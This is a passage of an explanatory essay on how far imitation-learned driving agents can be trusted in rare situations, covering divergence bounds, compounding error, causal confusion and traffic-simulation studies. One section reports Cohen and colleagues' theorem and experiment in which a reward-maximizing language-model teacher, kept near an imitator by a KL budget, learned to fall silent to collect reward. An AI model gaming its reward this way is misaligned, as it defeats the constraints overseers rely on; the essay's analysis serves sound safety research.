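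The problem could grow when developers train on the score directly. Pei and colleagues trained a model first by imitation, then with the realism score as the reward, and finally by imitation again. They limited how far the model could drift from its earlier behavior, but such a reward still rewards agreement with mislabeled collisions as well as human-like driving. Cornelisse thinks it is unclear how much of the ranking reflects meaningful human-likeness and how much reflects fitting to errors. Cornelisse would remove collisions and road departures from the realism score and treat them as hard constraints in ordinary driving.

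### Weighting an event and sampling a situation

Half of the weight in the score that Cornelisse analyzed goes to collisions and road departures. That weighting does not make a high score good evidence about safety in rare situations, because it affects how much a crash lowers the score but not which situations the test contains. A driver who copes well with ordinary traffic may never face a situation in the test that would make them crash.

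A driving examiner who held every test in July would learn nothing about how people drive on ice, even if avoiding crashes earned half or all of the marks. The examiner would have to hold some tests in winter.

The challenge scores 44,520 test scenes of eight seconds each, or about 99 hours of traffic. Wang and colleagues say each scene has two to eight road users to predict, which makes roughly 200 to 800 hours of individual behavior. Suppose a driver meets a certain emergency once in 10,000 hours, or about once in 27 years of driving an hour a day. If the scenes were a random sample of driving, they would most likely not include this emergency. They aren't quite a random sample, because Waymo selected them from longer recordings and some of them overlap. But Montali and colleagues say that the dataset has few examples of the rare situations that occur in real driving.

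If the emergency occurred in one scene and the agent crashed in all 32 rollouts, the collision feature would lower the final score by at most 0.25/44,520, or about 0.000006. It would take about 18 such scenes to lower the score by 0.0001. If collisions carried the entire weight, the effect would be only four times as large.

Closed-loop simulation helps a little, because a simulated driver can get into trouble within eight seconds and reach states that may appear in no recording. But every rollout starts from recorded traffic, so the driver has little time to get far from ordinary conditions. Montali and colleagues suggest "fattening the tails" by creating difficult starting situations or by searching real driving for more close calls and collisions. Either would change the mix of situations sampled, which the weights cannot do.

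The rollouts contain more information about rare events than the score does. Suppose an otherwise excellent agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of swerving into another car at every step, in every state. A challenge entry includes about 1.4 million rollouts of 80 steps each. If the program scored just one road user in each scene, about 1,140 rollouts would contain a crash. That count would be alarming, but those rollouts are only 0.08% of the total, so they would lower the realism score by about 0.0002.

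Some researchers do report the counts. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) gives rates of collisions, road departures and traffic violations next to the realism score, and covers all moving road users instead of only those the challenge scores. These rates depend on how researchers average them. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) warns that averaging scene by scene overweights scenes with few road users. One collision is a rate of 50% in a scene with two cars and 2% in a scene with fifty. The paper therefore also divides total events by total road users.

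Counting crashes would expose the agent that can swerve at any moment, because ordinary scenes give it many chances to swerve. But if no scene contains a falling mattress, the count would miss an agent that drives perfectly in ordinary traffic and accelerates when a mattress falls off the truck ahead.

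## What a small average difference proves about rare events

A developer might try to rule out failures that occur only in rare situations by showing that the overall difference between an agent's behavior and people's is tiny. Whether this works depends on how the difference is measured. The same small value can mean that a bad event is impossible under one measure but allow it a 1% chance under another.

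To compare the measures, suppose that a person and an imitator each make many trips in the same environment, with the same roads, weather and reactions from other road users. The driver's policy and the environment together determine the probability of each possible trajectory τ, which is P(τ) for the person and Q(τ) for the imitator. A bad event, such as driving through a closed railway barrier, is a set of trajectories with total probability p for the person and q for the imitator. The developer believes that p is tiny or zero and wants an upper limit on q.

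### Total variation distance

The *total variation distance* d is the largest gap between the two probabilities of any one event:

d = max |P(event) − Q(event)| = ½ × Σ |P(τ) − Q(τ)|

The total variation distance, d, runs from 0 to 1 and determines how well a discriminator could tell the person from the imitator. If a coin toss decides which of them drives, the best possible discriminator, after examining one trajectory, will guess the driver correctly with probability ½ + d/2, which is 50.5% when d is 0.01.

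The bad event is one of the events that the maximum covers, so

q ≤ p + d

With d = 0.01, something that no person does could happen on up to 1% of the imitator's trips. An imitator that copies a person exactly on 99% of trips and drives through the barrier on the rest would reach this limit. The limit is about 1% whether people cause the event once in 10,000 trips or once in a billion, because the formula adds d to p.

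A real discriminator can show that d is large but not that it is small. If it guesses correctly 52% of the time, d is at least 0.04, but d could be larger, because a better discriminator might guess correctly more often.

### KL divergence in both directions

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, compares probabilities by their ratio. It depends on whose trajectories the average covers. Averaging over human trajectories gives

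KL(human, imitator) = Σ P(τ) × log[P(τ) / Q(τ)]

The KL divergence between the human and the imitator is the average amount of evidence in one human trajectory that the human, rather than the imitator, produced it. With natural logarithms, this evidence is measured in nats, and each nat multiplies the odds that the human produced the trajectory by about 2.7.

To get a limit on q, sort the trajectories into those that contain the bad event and those that don't. Ignoring all other details can only lower the divergence, so

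p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ KL(human, imitator)

If people never cause the event, p is 0 and the first term vanishes. Writing e for the divergence in nats, what remains is −log(1 − q) ≤ e, or

q ≤ 1 − exp(−e)

For small e the right-hand side is about e, so a divergence of 0.01 nats allows a 1% chance that the imitator does something no person does. The imitator that drives through the barrier on 1% of its trips has a KL(human, imitator) of almost exactly 0.01 nats.

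Averaging over the imitator's trajectories gives

KL(imitator, human) = Σ Q(τ) × log[Q(τ) / P(τ)]

If the imitator ever does something that people never do, such as driving through the barrier, P(τ) is 0 for that trajectory and KL(imitator, human) is infinite. So if KL(imitator, human) is finite, q is 0 whenever p is 0.

The protection is weaker if people cause the event very rarely instead of never. Sorting the trajectories in the same way gives

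q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ KL(imitator, human)

If people cause an event once in a billion trips and KL(imitator, human) is 0.1, the imitator's rate q can reach about 0.7%, roughly seven million times the human rate p. That limit is much lower than the 9.5% allowed when KL(human, imitator) is 0.1. If the event were another billion times rarer among people, the 0.7% limit would fall only to about 0.3%, because it depends on the logarithm of p.

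### Hellinger distance and the largest ratio

Theorists who study imitation often use the squared *Hellinger distance*:

H² = Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))²

The squared Hellinger distance, H², runs from 0 to 2, though some authors halve it. Its square roots give extra weight to changes in small probabilities, so a rise from 0 to 1% counts as much as a rise from 25% to 36%. Sorting trajectories by whether they contain the bad event gives q ≤ (√p + H)², so an event that people never cause has a probability of at most H² under the model. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) notes that H² is never larger than the KL divergence, so a small KL divergence guarantees a small Hellinger distance, but a small Hellinger distance does not guarantee a small KL divergence.

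The strictest measure is the *maximum probability ratio* c, the largest value of Q(τ)/P(τ) over all trajectories. It gives

q ≤ c × p

If c = 2, the imitator causes every event at most twice as often as people do, so a one-in-a-billion event has a probability of at most two in a billion. But c is the largest ratio over all trajectories, not an average, so a single trajectory that the imitator makes far too probable can raise it. Ordinary test scores can't establish c. A limit that scales with p, the event's probability under human behavior, has to come from the agent's design. For example, the imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) is designed to ask its demonstrator for help.

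The table shows the highest q that each measure permits when it has a small value.

| Measure and its value | People never cause the event | People cause it once in a billion trips |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance, 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| KL(human, imitator), 0.01 nats | 1% | 1% |
| Squared Hellinger distance, 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| KL(imitator, human), 0.01 nats | 0 | 0.08% |
| Maximum probability ratio, 1.01 | 0 | 1.01 in a billion |

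### What training on human data controls

Behavior cloning reduces KL(human, imitator), which is weaker for safety than KL(imitator, human). The average cloning loss is KL(human, imitator) plus the unpredictability of human behavior, which no policy can change. This loss depends only on the probability the imitator gives to actions people took. To compute KL(imitator, human), a developer would have to let the imitator act and find out how likely a person would have been to take each of its actions. Recordings of people don't contain that information for actions nobody took. Cohen and colleagues write that a small KL(human, imitator) is typically all one can expect from training an imitator.

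KL(human, imitator) penalizes an imitator heavily for leaving out things people do, but only lightly for adding things they don't. Suppose drivers pull over for a funeral procession once in 10,000 trips, and a set of 5,000 recorded trips includes no such stop. The policy that best fits the recordings will give pulling over a probability of zero, which makes KL(human, imitator) infinite. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a biased coin. By contrast, an imitator that drives through a railway barrier on 1% of trips adds only 0.01 nats to the divergence.

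A low average difference can also occur alongside dangerous omissions, such as failing to brake for a child. Chen and colleagues prove that the share of human trajectories to which the imitator assigns a probability at least N times too small is at most KL(human, imitator) / (log N − 1). With a divergence of 0.01 and N = 1,000, that share could be as high as 0.17%, which might include every trip on which a person had to brake for a child.

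Developers usually don't know the divergence because, as Chen and colleagues point out, it depends on the true human probabilities, which nobody has. They can measure the loss, which for a fixed list of possible actions is an upper limit on the divergence, but often a very loose one. The driving models of Wang and colleagues reached a loss of 1.49 on held-out data. Much of that loss must reflect real variety in how people drive. If a developer had to treat all of it as divergence, the formula 1 − exp(−e) would allow a chance as high as 77%, at a single step, of an action that no person would take.

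An agent that developers build from an imitator may also not be close to people, even if the imitator is. Developers often improve an imitator with rewards while keeping KL(agent, imitator) small. Cohen and colleagues show that KL(agent, imitator) and KL(human, imitator) can both be tiny while KL(agent, human) is infinite. One act that people never choose, but that the imitator and the agent both choose occasionally, is enough to cause this.

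They also prove that a limit on total variation distance would work badly here even if the imitator were a perfect copy of a trustworthy person. An agent that maximizes reward within such a limit makes an action more probable only if that action earns the most reward, and it uses the full distance d to do so. A purely cloned policy is not trained to maximize reward, and its errors may be spread over many harmless differences.

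### A limit on every event at once

Closeness over whole trajectories is still a strong property. Suppose a developer could show that d is at most 0.001 for ten-minute trips in a certain city. The imitator would then cause any given event on at most 1 more trip per 1,000 than people do. This is bounded behavior in the strict sense, and it covers events nobody has thought of, so the developer doesn't need a list of hazards.

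The limit is informative only about events that are common compared with d. If people brake sharply on 1% of trips, the imitator does so on between 0.9% and 1.1%. But if people hit a pedestrian on one trip in a million, the imitator could do so about 1,000 times as often. A thousand agents driving around the clock make 144,000 ten-minute trips a day, so the limit would allow about 144 such collisions a day, though an imitator with the same d might cause none. Ruling out these collisions this way would require a much smaller d, and measuring such a small difference would take a great many trips.

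The guarantee also applies only to the environment in which the developer established it. Suppose only the mix of starting situations changes. If no situation becomes more than k times as common, d grows at most k-fold, so a tenfold increase in icy mornings could raise d from 0.001 to 0.01. If a situation appears that never occurred before, no value of k is large enough, and the old measurement puts no limit on d. It also puts no limit on d if other drivers start to react differently.

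### Inside a rare set of states

Most human-likeness scores average over single states instead of whole trajectories. Let d now be the average difference between the person's and the imitator's action probabilities, using total variation distance in each state. If a rare set of states makes up a share r of the test, then

d = r × (difference inside the set) + (1 − r) × (difference outside it)

The difference outside the set can't be negative, so

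difference inside the set ≤ d/r

If the average difference d is 0.01, the difference on a set that makes up 10% of the test can be at most 0.1. For a set that makes up 2%, the limit is 0.5. Once the set's share r falls below 1%, d/r is greater than 1, and the formula gives no information because no difference can exceed 1.

The agent from the earlier example disagreed with people on 1 step in 100,000, and its bad states also made up 1 step in 100,000. All of the disagreements could have fallen in those states, so the agent could do the wrong thing every time it meets one. We can conclude nothing about its behavior there from the 99.999% agreement figure alone. To show that it goes wrong in at most 1% of those states, a developer would need an agreement figure of 99.99999%. Even that figure would put no limit on how often the agent goes wrong in an emergency that occurs once in ten million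 steps.

KL divergence weakens in the same way. If KL(human, imitator) averages 0.01 nats over the test, it can still be 10 nats inside a set that makes up 0.1% of the test. There, the imitator could have a 99.995% chance, or 1 − exp(−10), of doing something people never do. If KL(imitator, human) is 10 nats inside the set instead, the imitator can't do anything that people never do there, but it could always do something they do only once in 22,000 times. Only a ratio limit that holds in every state keeps its full strength, because it doesn't involve an average.

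Scoring the rare states separately avoids dividing by r, but a developer can do this only for states they know to look for and have enough recordings of.

### From single steps to whole trajectories

A driver makes thousands of choices on one trip, and small differences can add up. Suppose the imitator disagrees with a person on a share ε of steps, measured in states that people reach. Imagine the two driving the same trip side by side. Until their first disagreement they are in the same states, so the measured figure applies. The chance that they disagree at some point in T steps is therefore at most T × ε, and for any bad event

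q ≤ p + Tε

A ten-minute trip at ten steps a second has T = 6,000 steps. If the average difference per step is ε = 1/100,000, then Tε is 0.06, so 99.999% agreement per step still allows up to a 6% chance per trip of something no person does. This upper bound reaches 100% after about 2.8 hours.

After the first disagreement, things can get worse. The imitator may be in a state that people don't reach, where the agreement figure no longer applies, and it may make mistakes at every remaining step. This is *compounding error*, and something similar happened to the table-game agent after the collision. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the total cost of the imitator's mistakes can grow with the square of the trip length. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

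imitator's total cost ≤ person's total cost + T²ε

One factor of T counts the chances to make a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that mistake can spoil. For the ten-minute trip, T²ε is 360 bad steps, whereas the agreement figure seems to imply 0.06.

The quadratic growth can happen. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite as an example a sequence-prediction problem in which each prediction depends on the one before. With the same error rate and 6,000 steps, their formula gives about 173 mistakes on average.

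It doesn't have to happen, though. If a person who took over after a mistake could recover with at most u extra bad steps in total, and the developer measures ε in states the imitator itself reaches, the imitator averages at most uTε extra bad steps per trip. With u = 10, that is 0.6. Ross and colleagues designed a training method, DAgger, to collect the data this requires. The imitator drives, a person labels the states it reaches with the right actions, and the developer adds these to the training data and repeats.

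KL divergence also accumulates over a run, since the total is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, a language model played a teacher and earned rewards for positive replies from a simulated student. The researchers limited KL(agent, imitator) to 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), or less than 0.08 nats per token if spread evenly. The agent instead used much of the 20 nats early to switch to saying nothing, and staying silent then added very little divergence. Maximum ratios multiply, so a ratio of 1.01 at every step could become about 21,000 over 1,000 steps.

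### A better guarantee for log-loss training

The quadratic formula starts from the share of steps on which the imitator disagrees with the human. Behavior cloning usually minimizes log loss instead, and newer theory uses this. The log losses on a trajectory's steps add up to the negative log of the whole trajectory's probability, apart from terms that depend only on the environment. Training therefore fits the distribution of whole trajectories, even though the program processes one step at a time.

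Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, state the resulting guarantee. Suppose the developer chooses from M possible policies, one of which is exactly the demonstrator's, and trains on n independent trajectories. With probability at least 1 − δ,

H² ≤ 2 × log(M/δ) / n

The bound on H² does not include the trip length T. Longer trips need not make the imitator less faithful, partly because each one also provides more recorded steps. If people never cause an event, the imitator causes it with probability at most H², so doubling the number of recorded trips halves the bound on the probability of every such event.

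The limit can still be too loose to help with rare events. If a million bits are enough to specify a policy, log M is about 693,000. Getting H² down to 0.01 with 99% confidence would then take about 139 million ten-minute trips, or 23 million hours of driving, and would still allow a 1% chance of a rare event per trip. This is a worst-case calculation, and real networks may learn from much less data, but a developer who wants to prove a limit can't assume that they will.

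The guarantee also requires that one of the available policies matches the demonstrator exactly. None does if, for example, the driver responds to a siren and the car has only cameras. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the error can then grow with trip length again. If the best available policy has a squared Hellinger distance of 0.0001 from the demonstrator, the policy that training finds could be at a distance on the order of 0.1 after 1,000 steps. They also show that every training objective that adds up losses step by step has this problem in the worst case. A method that avoids it exists in theory but requires an impractical amount of computation.

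Mistakes by the demonstrator cause a different difficulty. A developer may want a car that drives like a careful person but have recordings of someone who occasionally slips. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) model the demonstrator as following a good policy but taking random actions on some share of steps. They prove that the number of recordings needed to match the good policy can grow exponentially with trip length. With slips on 1% of steps, only about one 1,000-step recording in 23,000 contains no slip. If the learner can instead act and query the same imperfect demonstrator about what to do in the states it reaches, the amount of data needed grows much more slowly.

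### When actions are continuous

All these step-by-step guarantees need the imitator to have a good chance of choosing exactly the person's action. That makes sense for a key press but not for a steering angle, which can take any value in a range. If the person turns the wheel by 3 degrees and the imitator by 3.001, the actions differ, so the total variation distance is 1. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a learner can come arbitrarily close to such a demonstrator on average and still never match an action exactly.

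We could instead measure how far the imitator's actions are from the demonstrator's, but a small distance in training can still become a large one in use. Simchowitz and colleagues construct control problems in which the demonstrator acts smoothly and predictably and the effects of any disturbance die away quickly. If the imitator is also a smooth, simple policy, its error after T steps of use can still be at least about 1.05^T times the best achievable training error, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200 steps, or 20 seconds of driving.

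They also prove a version of the result for events. The demonstrator never incurs a particular penalty, but in a long enough run the imitator incurs it with a probability that more recordings do not reduce to zero. Cutting the training error tenfold delays the growth by about 47 steps, or less than five seconds.

The proof uses two systems, each with its own demonstrator, and the two sets of recordings look identical. Neither set shows how the demonstrator corrects a small sideways error, so an imitator can't tell which system it is in and has to guess a correction, a. In one example, each step multiplies the sideways error by 1.5 + a in one system and by −0.875 + a in the other. Each demonstrator uses the correction that makes its own factor zero. The two factors differ by 2.375, so whatever the imitator guesses, at least one of them has an absolute value of 1.1875 or more, and in that system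 the error grows with each step.

Simchowitz and colleagues also tested the construction in an experiment. As training continued, the cloned policy's error on held-out recordings fell while its error in use rose. Random actions did better over time than every policy trained on the recordings, because the system damps out disturbances on its own.

This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show that real robots behave this way. More complex policies can avoid the exponential growth. In the experiment, policies that committed to several actions at a time (action chunking) did so. Rounding continuous actions to a fixed list doesn't fully solve the problem, because the rounding error can compound too. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) looks for conditions under which it doesn't.

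Better recordings can also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that a good fit to a demonstrator's recordings shows a match only near the recorded trajectories. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the demonstrator reliably corrects disturbances and the recordings spread widely enough around the usual path. Recordings of a driver who never leaves the center of the lane would not meet the second condition.

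## Why imitators depart from human behavior where data is thin

An imitator can differ little from humans on average and still do anything in rare states. It might act as a person would, since trained systems often cope with situations missing from their data. But imitation learning has several known weaknesses that matter most where recordings of human behavior are sparse, and researchers have measured some of their effects in simulated traffic.

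### Many policies fit the same recordings

Suppose every recording in a dataset shows city driving at about 15 meters per second, with drivers staying about 30 meters behind the car ahead. An imitator could learn to keep a gap of 30 meters or a gap of two seconds. At 15 meters per second, both rules produce the same actions, so they get the same loss and the same human-likeness score, and nothing in the recordings favors the rule that people actually follow. On a highway at 30 meters per second, the two-second rule leaves a gap of 60 meters, while the 30-meter rule still leaves 30.

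D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Which one it returns can depend on details that seem unimportant, such as the random numbers that set a network's starting weights.

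The team looked for this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They trained models repeatedly on the same data, changing only details such as the random seed. The resulting versions did about equally well on ordinary held-out data, but their results on stress tests varied. If the stress tests had only been harder, all the versions should have done worse by about the same amount.

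None of these systems controlled anything, so the study doesn't show how large the effect is for imitators. But it does give developers a reason to repeat tests, because a company that retrains its driving policy every month can't assume last month's findings about rare states still apply, even if the human-likeness score hasn't changed. Krueger worried about a planner with the wrong time horizon. It would be an extreme case, because it could match a shopkeeper's orders in every recorded season.

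Many rare driving situations combine conditions that are more common separately. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a slippery road, a delayed reaction and poor visibility. If each occurred independently in 1% of driving, all three would occur together in one moment out of a million. Recordings could then contain thousands of examples of people handling each condition but almost none of people handling all three at once.

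People also vary more in emergencies. Li and colleagues note that when an obstacle suddenly appears, some drivers brake hard, some swerve and some freeze. A handful of recordings is too few to estimate how common each response is. Even an American project that recorded millions of miles of driving captured only 1,000 to 2,000 crashes, most of them minor.

### Cues that accompany the right action

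An imitator can also learn to respond to something that merely accompanies the right action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, in which a car has a light that shows whether the driver is braking. A driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, so an imitator that sees the light can predict the driver's next action well without looking at the road.

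As an invented example, suppose an obstacle appears once in every 1,000 steps and stays for 50 steps, and the driver brakes on exactly those 50. An imitator that brakes whenever the light was on at the previous step makes two mistakes. It misses the first step of braking, when the light is still off, and brakes for one step too long at the end. It therefore agrees with the driver on 99.8% of steps. If an obstacle appeared only once in 200,000 steps, the imitator would agree on 99.999%.

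In a closed-loop test, this imitator never brakes, because it brakes only after the light has come on, which happens only after it has braked. The problem didn't show in the recordings because a person had always braked first.

*Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this problem in an agent that plays 3D video games. The agent receives recent screen images and its own recent actions. Because it can predict the next action fairly well by repeating the last one, it has an incentive to ignore the screen. The team kept the past actions in the input anyway, because with them the agent held keys down for several frames at a time, as human players do, which made its play look more human.

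A cue can be something no person would notice. The same team found that their models did well on training measures but played poorly, partly because one program had shrunk the images for training and another shrank them during play. The two sets of images looked identical to people, but their pixels differed slightly. Making the two programs produce exactly the same pixels helped, as did randomly varying the training images.

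Sometimes the cause of a driver's behavior is missing from the data. A car's sensors may record the vehicle ahead braking but not the obstacle it brakes for. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* argues that traffic models trained on such recordings learn to brake without a reason. In one case, a recorded vehicle slowed down, probably for something out of view, and disappeared from the data after about four seconds. A simulated driver copied the slowing and stopped in the middle of an empty road. It received a realism score of 0.6120, while a corrected driver that kept moving received 0.5103.

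More recordings from the same sensors would still not show the missing obstacle. They can help a policy learn that the brake light does not cause braking, because the first moment of each braking event shows this. But these moments are rare, so a policy that gets all of them wrong loses very little of its score.

### Uncertainty about people becomes behavior

A predictor with little evidence should not be certain. Suppose a person has faced a situation ten times and braked every time. Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 12 chance that the person will do something else next time. After 10,000 such observations, the chance falls to 1 in 10,002. The person may always brake, but ten observations aren't enough to establish that.

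This caution is harmless in a weather forecast, because predicting a 5% chance of rain doesn't affect the weather. An imitator, however, usually chooses an action at random according to its predicted probabilities. If it assigns a 1 in 12 chance to not braking, it will fail to brake about one time in 12, even if every person would brake.

An imitator that always took its most probable action would lose much of the variety in human behavior, and in a novel state that action might still be wrong. Real networks don't follow Laplace's rule, and some are far too confident in unfamiliar states. Better calibration would not solve the problem, because even a perfectly careful predictor would have to leave some probability on actions that the person would never take.

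### A theorem about unprecedented events

Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent maximizing a reward can exploit this leftover probability while staying close to an imitator, as measured by KL(agent, imitator). Developers hope that such an agent will also stay close to the people the imitator copies.

That hope relies on the *triangle inequality*, which KL divergence doesn't obey. For distances on a map, this rule means that two towns within a mile of a third are at most two miles apart. KL divergence has no such limit, which is why KL(agent, human) could be infinite in the earlier example of an act that people never choose.

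The theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the person's actions. Each extra bit of program length halves a program's starting weight, so simple explanations count for more. The imitator then updates the weights as it sees what the person does. The proof works roughly like this:

1. Choose an event that has never happened in the data or since, such as the first snowfall in a certain city.
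2. For each program that might describe the person, write a second version. It acts exactly as the first does until the event happens, and then switches to a plan that earns nearly the highest possible reward.
3. The second version is longer by some number of bits, Δ, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
4. Both versions have made the same predictions so far, so no amount of past data can change the ratio between their weights.
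5. When the event happens, at least a share of about 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's probability is therefore on the reward-seeking plan.
6. An agent that adopts this plan has a divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits over its whole remaining life.

The extra length is

Δ = K(reward) + K(event) + K(target) + d

where K is the length of the shortest program that computes something. The target is a number that tells the search for a plan when the expected reward is high enough, and d is a small constant for the code that carries out the search. The simpler the event and the reward, the smaller the divergence. The people in the data may never have done anything like the plan, and this doesn't affect the limit.

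More data helps only by making simple events less likely to be new. Almost everything is new to a one-month-old, but a forty-year-old still has some simple first experiences, though fewer. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

### What the theorem implies for imitation alone

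The theorem's first five steps describe the imitator's probabilities, and they also apply to a pure imitator. In a new situation, an ideal imitator assigns some probability to inhuman behavior, and more to simple kinds than to complicated ones. But the theorem does not show that a pure imitator would follow the reward-seeking plan. An agent trained only to imitate does not search for the plan with the highest reward, so it would adopt that plan only by chance.

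If Δ is 20 bits, the guaranteed share is about one in a million, so a thousand imitators that each met one such event a day would make the switch about once in three years. If Δ is 100 bits, the share is about 1 in 10³⁰, which is low enough to ignore for that particular plan. But a reward-seeking agent could still make the switch every time if its developer allowed a divergence of 100 bits (about 69 nats).

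This fits Cohen and Hutter's defense of imitation. They described a model that acts like a human except in a few special contexts as a cumbersome explanation of the data, and Δ measures how cumbersome it is. A plan to take over the world would probably need many extra bits. Freezing or repeating the last action forever would need few, so an ideal imitator that did something inhuman in a new situation would more likely do something of this kind. But the theorem gives only lower bounds on these probabilities, so it can't certify that any of them is small.

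Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument in their teaching experiment, which used the language model Mixtral as the imitator. Agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing. Once the teacher fell silent, the student did too, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Agents with a budget of 10 nats couldn't force this outcome, but they still used nearly the whole budget moving toward it.

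Ten nats correspond roughly to something the imitator would do in 1 out of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that as many as 1 in 22,000 conversations in the training data had a teacher who kept answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from people than from the imitator. They didn't count such conversations, so their claim about the training data is a plausible guess. Another language model compared the transcripts and rated the original model's teaching above that of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time.

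The experiment confirms that an optimizer can push a real imitator into a simple, inhuman pattern with little divergence. It doesn't confirm that the plans with the highest reward are generally simple, which the theorem also assumes. The researchers expected such silence to be fairly unlikely when sampling from the imitator without any reward. For an imitator that acts alone, measuring how often it does things that people rarely do gives better evidence.

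### Normal driving and crashes at a roundabout

*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes NeuralNDE, a traffic simulator built to imitate drivers at a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The researchers could check both its ordinary driving and its crashes against reality because roadside sensors tracked the real vehicles and police reports described the real crashes. The real drivers had 1.21 crashes per 10,000 kilometers.

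The simulator's central network takes in the last two seconds of every vehicle's movement and predicts what all of them will do next. Yan and colleagues trained it both to predict recorded movements and to fool a discriminator. They report that the network can match normal driving accurately, but its simulated vehicles crash unrealistically often because the training data come overwhelmingly from normal driving. They therefore added two more parts to the simulator.

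One is a *conflict critic*, which checks before each 0.4-second step whether the predicted movements would make two vehicles collide. If they would, the critic either allows the crash, with a certain probability, or passes the movements to a *safety network*, which changes them to avoid the crash. The team trained the safety network to copy a rule from physics in which two vehicles about to collide push each other apart. They did not train it on human emergency maneuvers.

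The team chose the critic's acceptance probability by trial and correction:

new acceptance = old acceptance × (real crash rate / simulated crash rate)

If the simulated drivers crashed ten times too often, for example, the team cut the acceptance probability to a tenth and ran the simulation again. They then set a separate probability for each type of crash, such as rear-end collisions, so that its share of simulated crashes matched its share in the police reports.

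In about 15,000 simulated hours, the complete system had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometers, close to the real rate of 1.21. Yan and colleagues also tested versions with parts removed and report that the safety network reduced the error in measures such as the crash rate by several orders of magnitude. If vehicles without that network crashed a thousand times too often, they would crash about once every eight kilometers.

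The crash rates therefore match closely because the team adjusted the system to fit the measured rates, not because the imitator learned them from watching people drive. The results for crash severity and for the distances between vehicles in near misses are better evidence of realism, because they matched reality well without being calibration targets.

The network may not be the only cause. Yan and colleagues trained it with the safety network already attached, partly so that training could focus on realistic interaction instead of safety. Without that protection, it might have learned to be somewhat more careful, but it would still have had very few crashes or narrow escapes to learn from.

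The method also suited this roundabout because its real crash rate per mile was about 200 times the average that Yan and colleagues cite for human drivers, which provided enough crashes to calibrate against. A developer could not set an acceptance probability this way for an event that has happened only once or never.

### Failures in harder scenes

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo (2022) compared imitators in easier and harder traffic. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. A separate model ranked the scenes by how likely one of Waymo's planning programs was to crash or nearly crash in them. The researchers then ran each agent in simulation and counted a failure if it hit something or left the road.

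They also trained agents with a mixture of cloning and reinforcement learning. The reward penalized getting within about a meter of another object or the road's edge, and the agents learned the rest of their driving style from cloning. Both shaped the agents' behavior in states that the recordings covered well, but in unfamiliar states the influence came mostly from the reward. The table compares some of these agents. The last column gives the distance each agent covered along its route as a share of the human driver's distance.

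| Training method and data | Failures in hardest 1% | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, all scenes | 9.74% | 4.35% | 99% |
| Cloning, hardest 10% | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Cloning, hardest 1% | 7.66% | 6.85% | 94% |
| Cloning and reward, hardest 10% | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The cloned agent trained on all scenes failed more than twice as often in the hardest 1% of scenes as it did overall. These scenes would account for only about 0.1 of the 4.35 percentage points in its overall failure rate, so an improvement there would barely affect the average. Most of its failures happened in scenes that were not especially hard, so thin data was not its only problem.

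Cloning from only the hardest 10% cut failures in the hardest test scenes by about 40%, even though this subset contained one-sixteenth as many training scenes as the full dataset. Training on only the hardest 1% worked less well, presumably because it left too few scenes. An imitator needs many examples of ordinary driving as well as examples of trouble.

Adding the reward removed most of the remaining gap between hard and ordinary scenes. It also made the agent less like the recorded drivers in one respect, since the agent covered 12% less distance. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for making progress recovered much of the lost distance without a large rise in failures.

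The simulation exaggerated some of the failures because other vehicles followed their recorded paths and couldn't react. An agent that drove more slowly than the original driver could therefore be hit from behind. Collisions of this general kind made up 15 of the 40 failures that the team sorted by type for the agent trained with a reward, and 6 of 40 for an imitator trained in closed loop. The hardest 1% is also only a rough stand-in for rare states, since a scene that occurs once in a hundred is common compared with a mattress falling off a truck.

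### Similar distances, different crash rates

By 2026, traffic models had become much better at resembling people, but their collision rates were still higher than human rates. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation* compares several models on the same recorded scenes. It uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, to measure how closely the models' overall distributions of speeds, turns and distances match those of real traffic.

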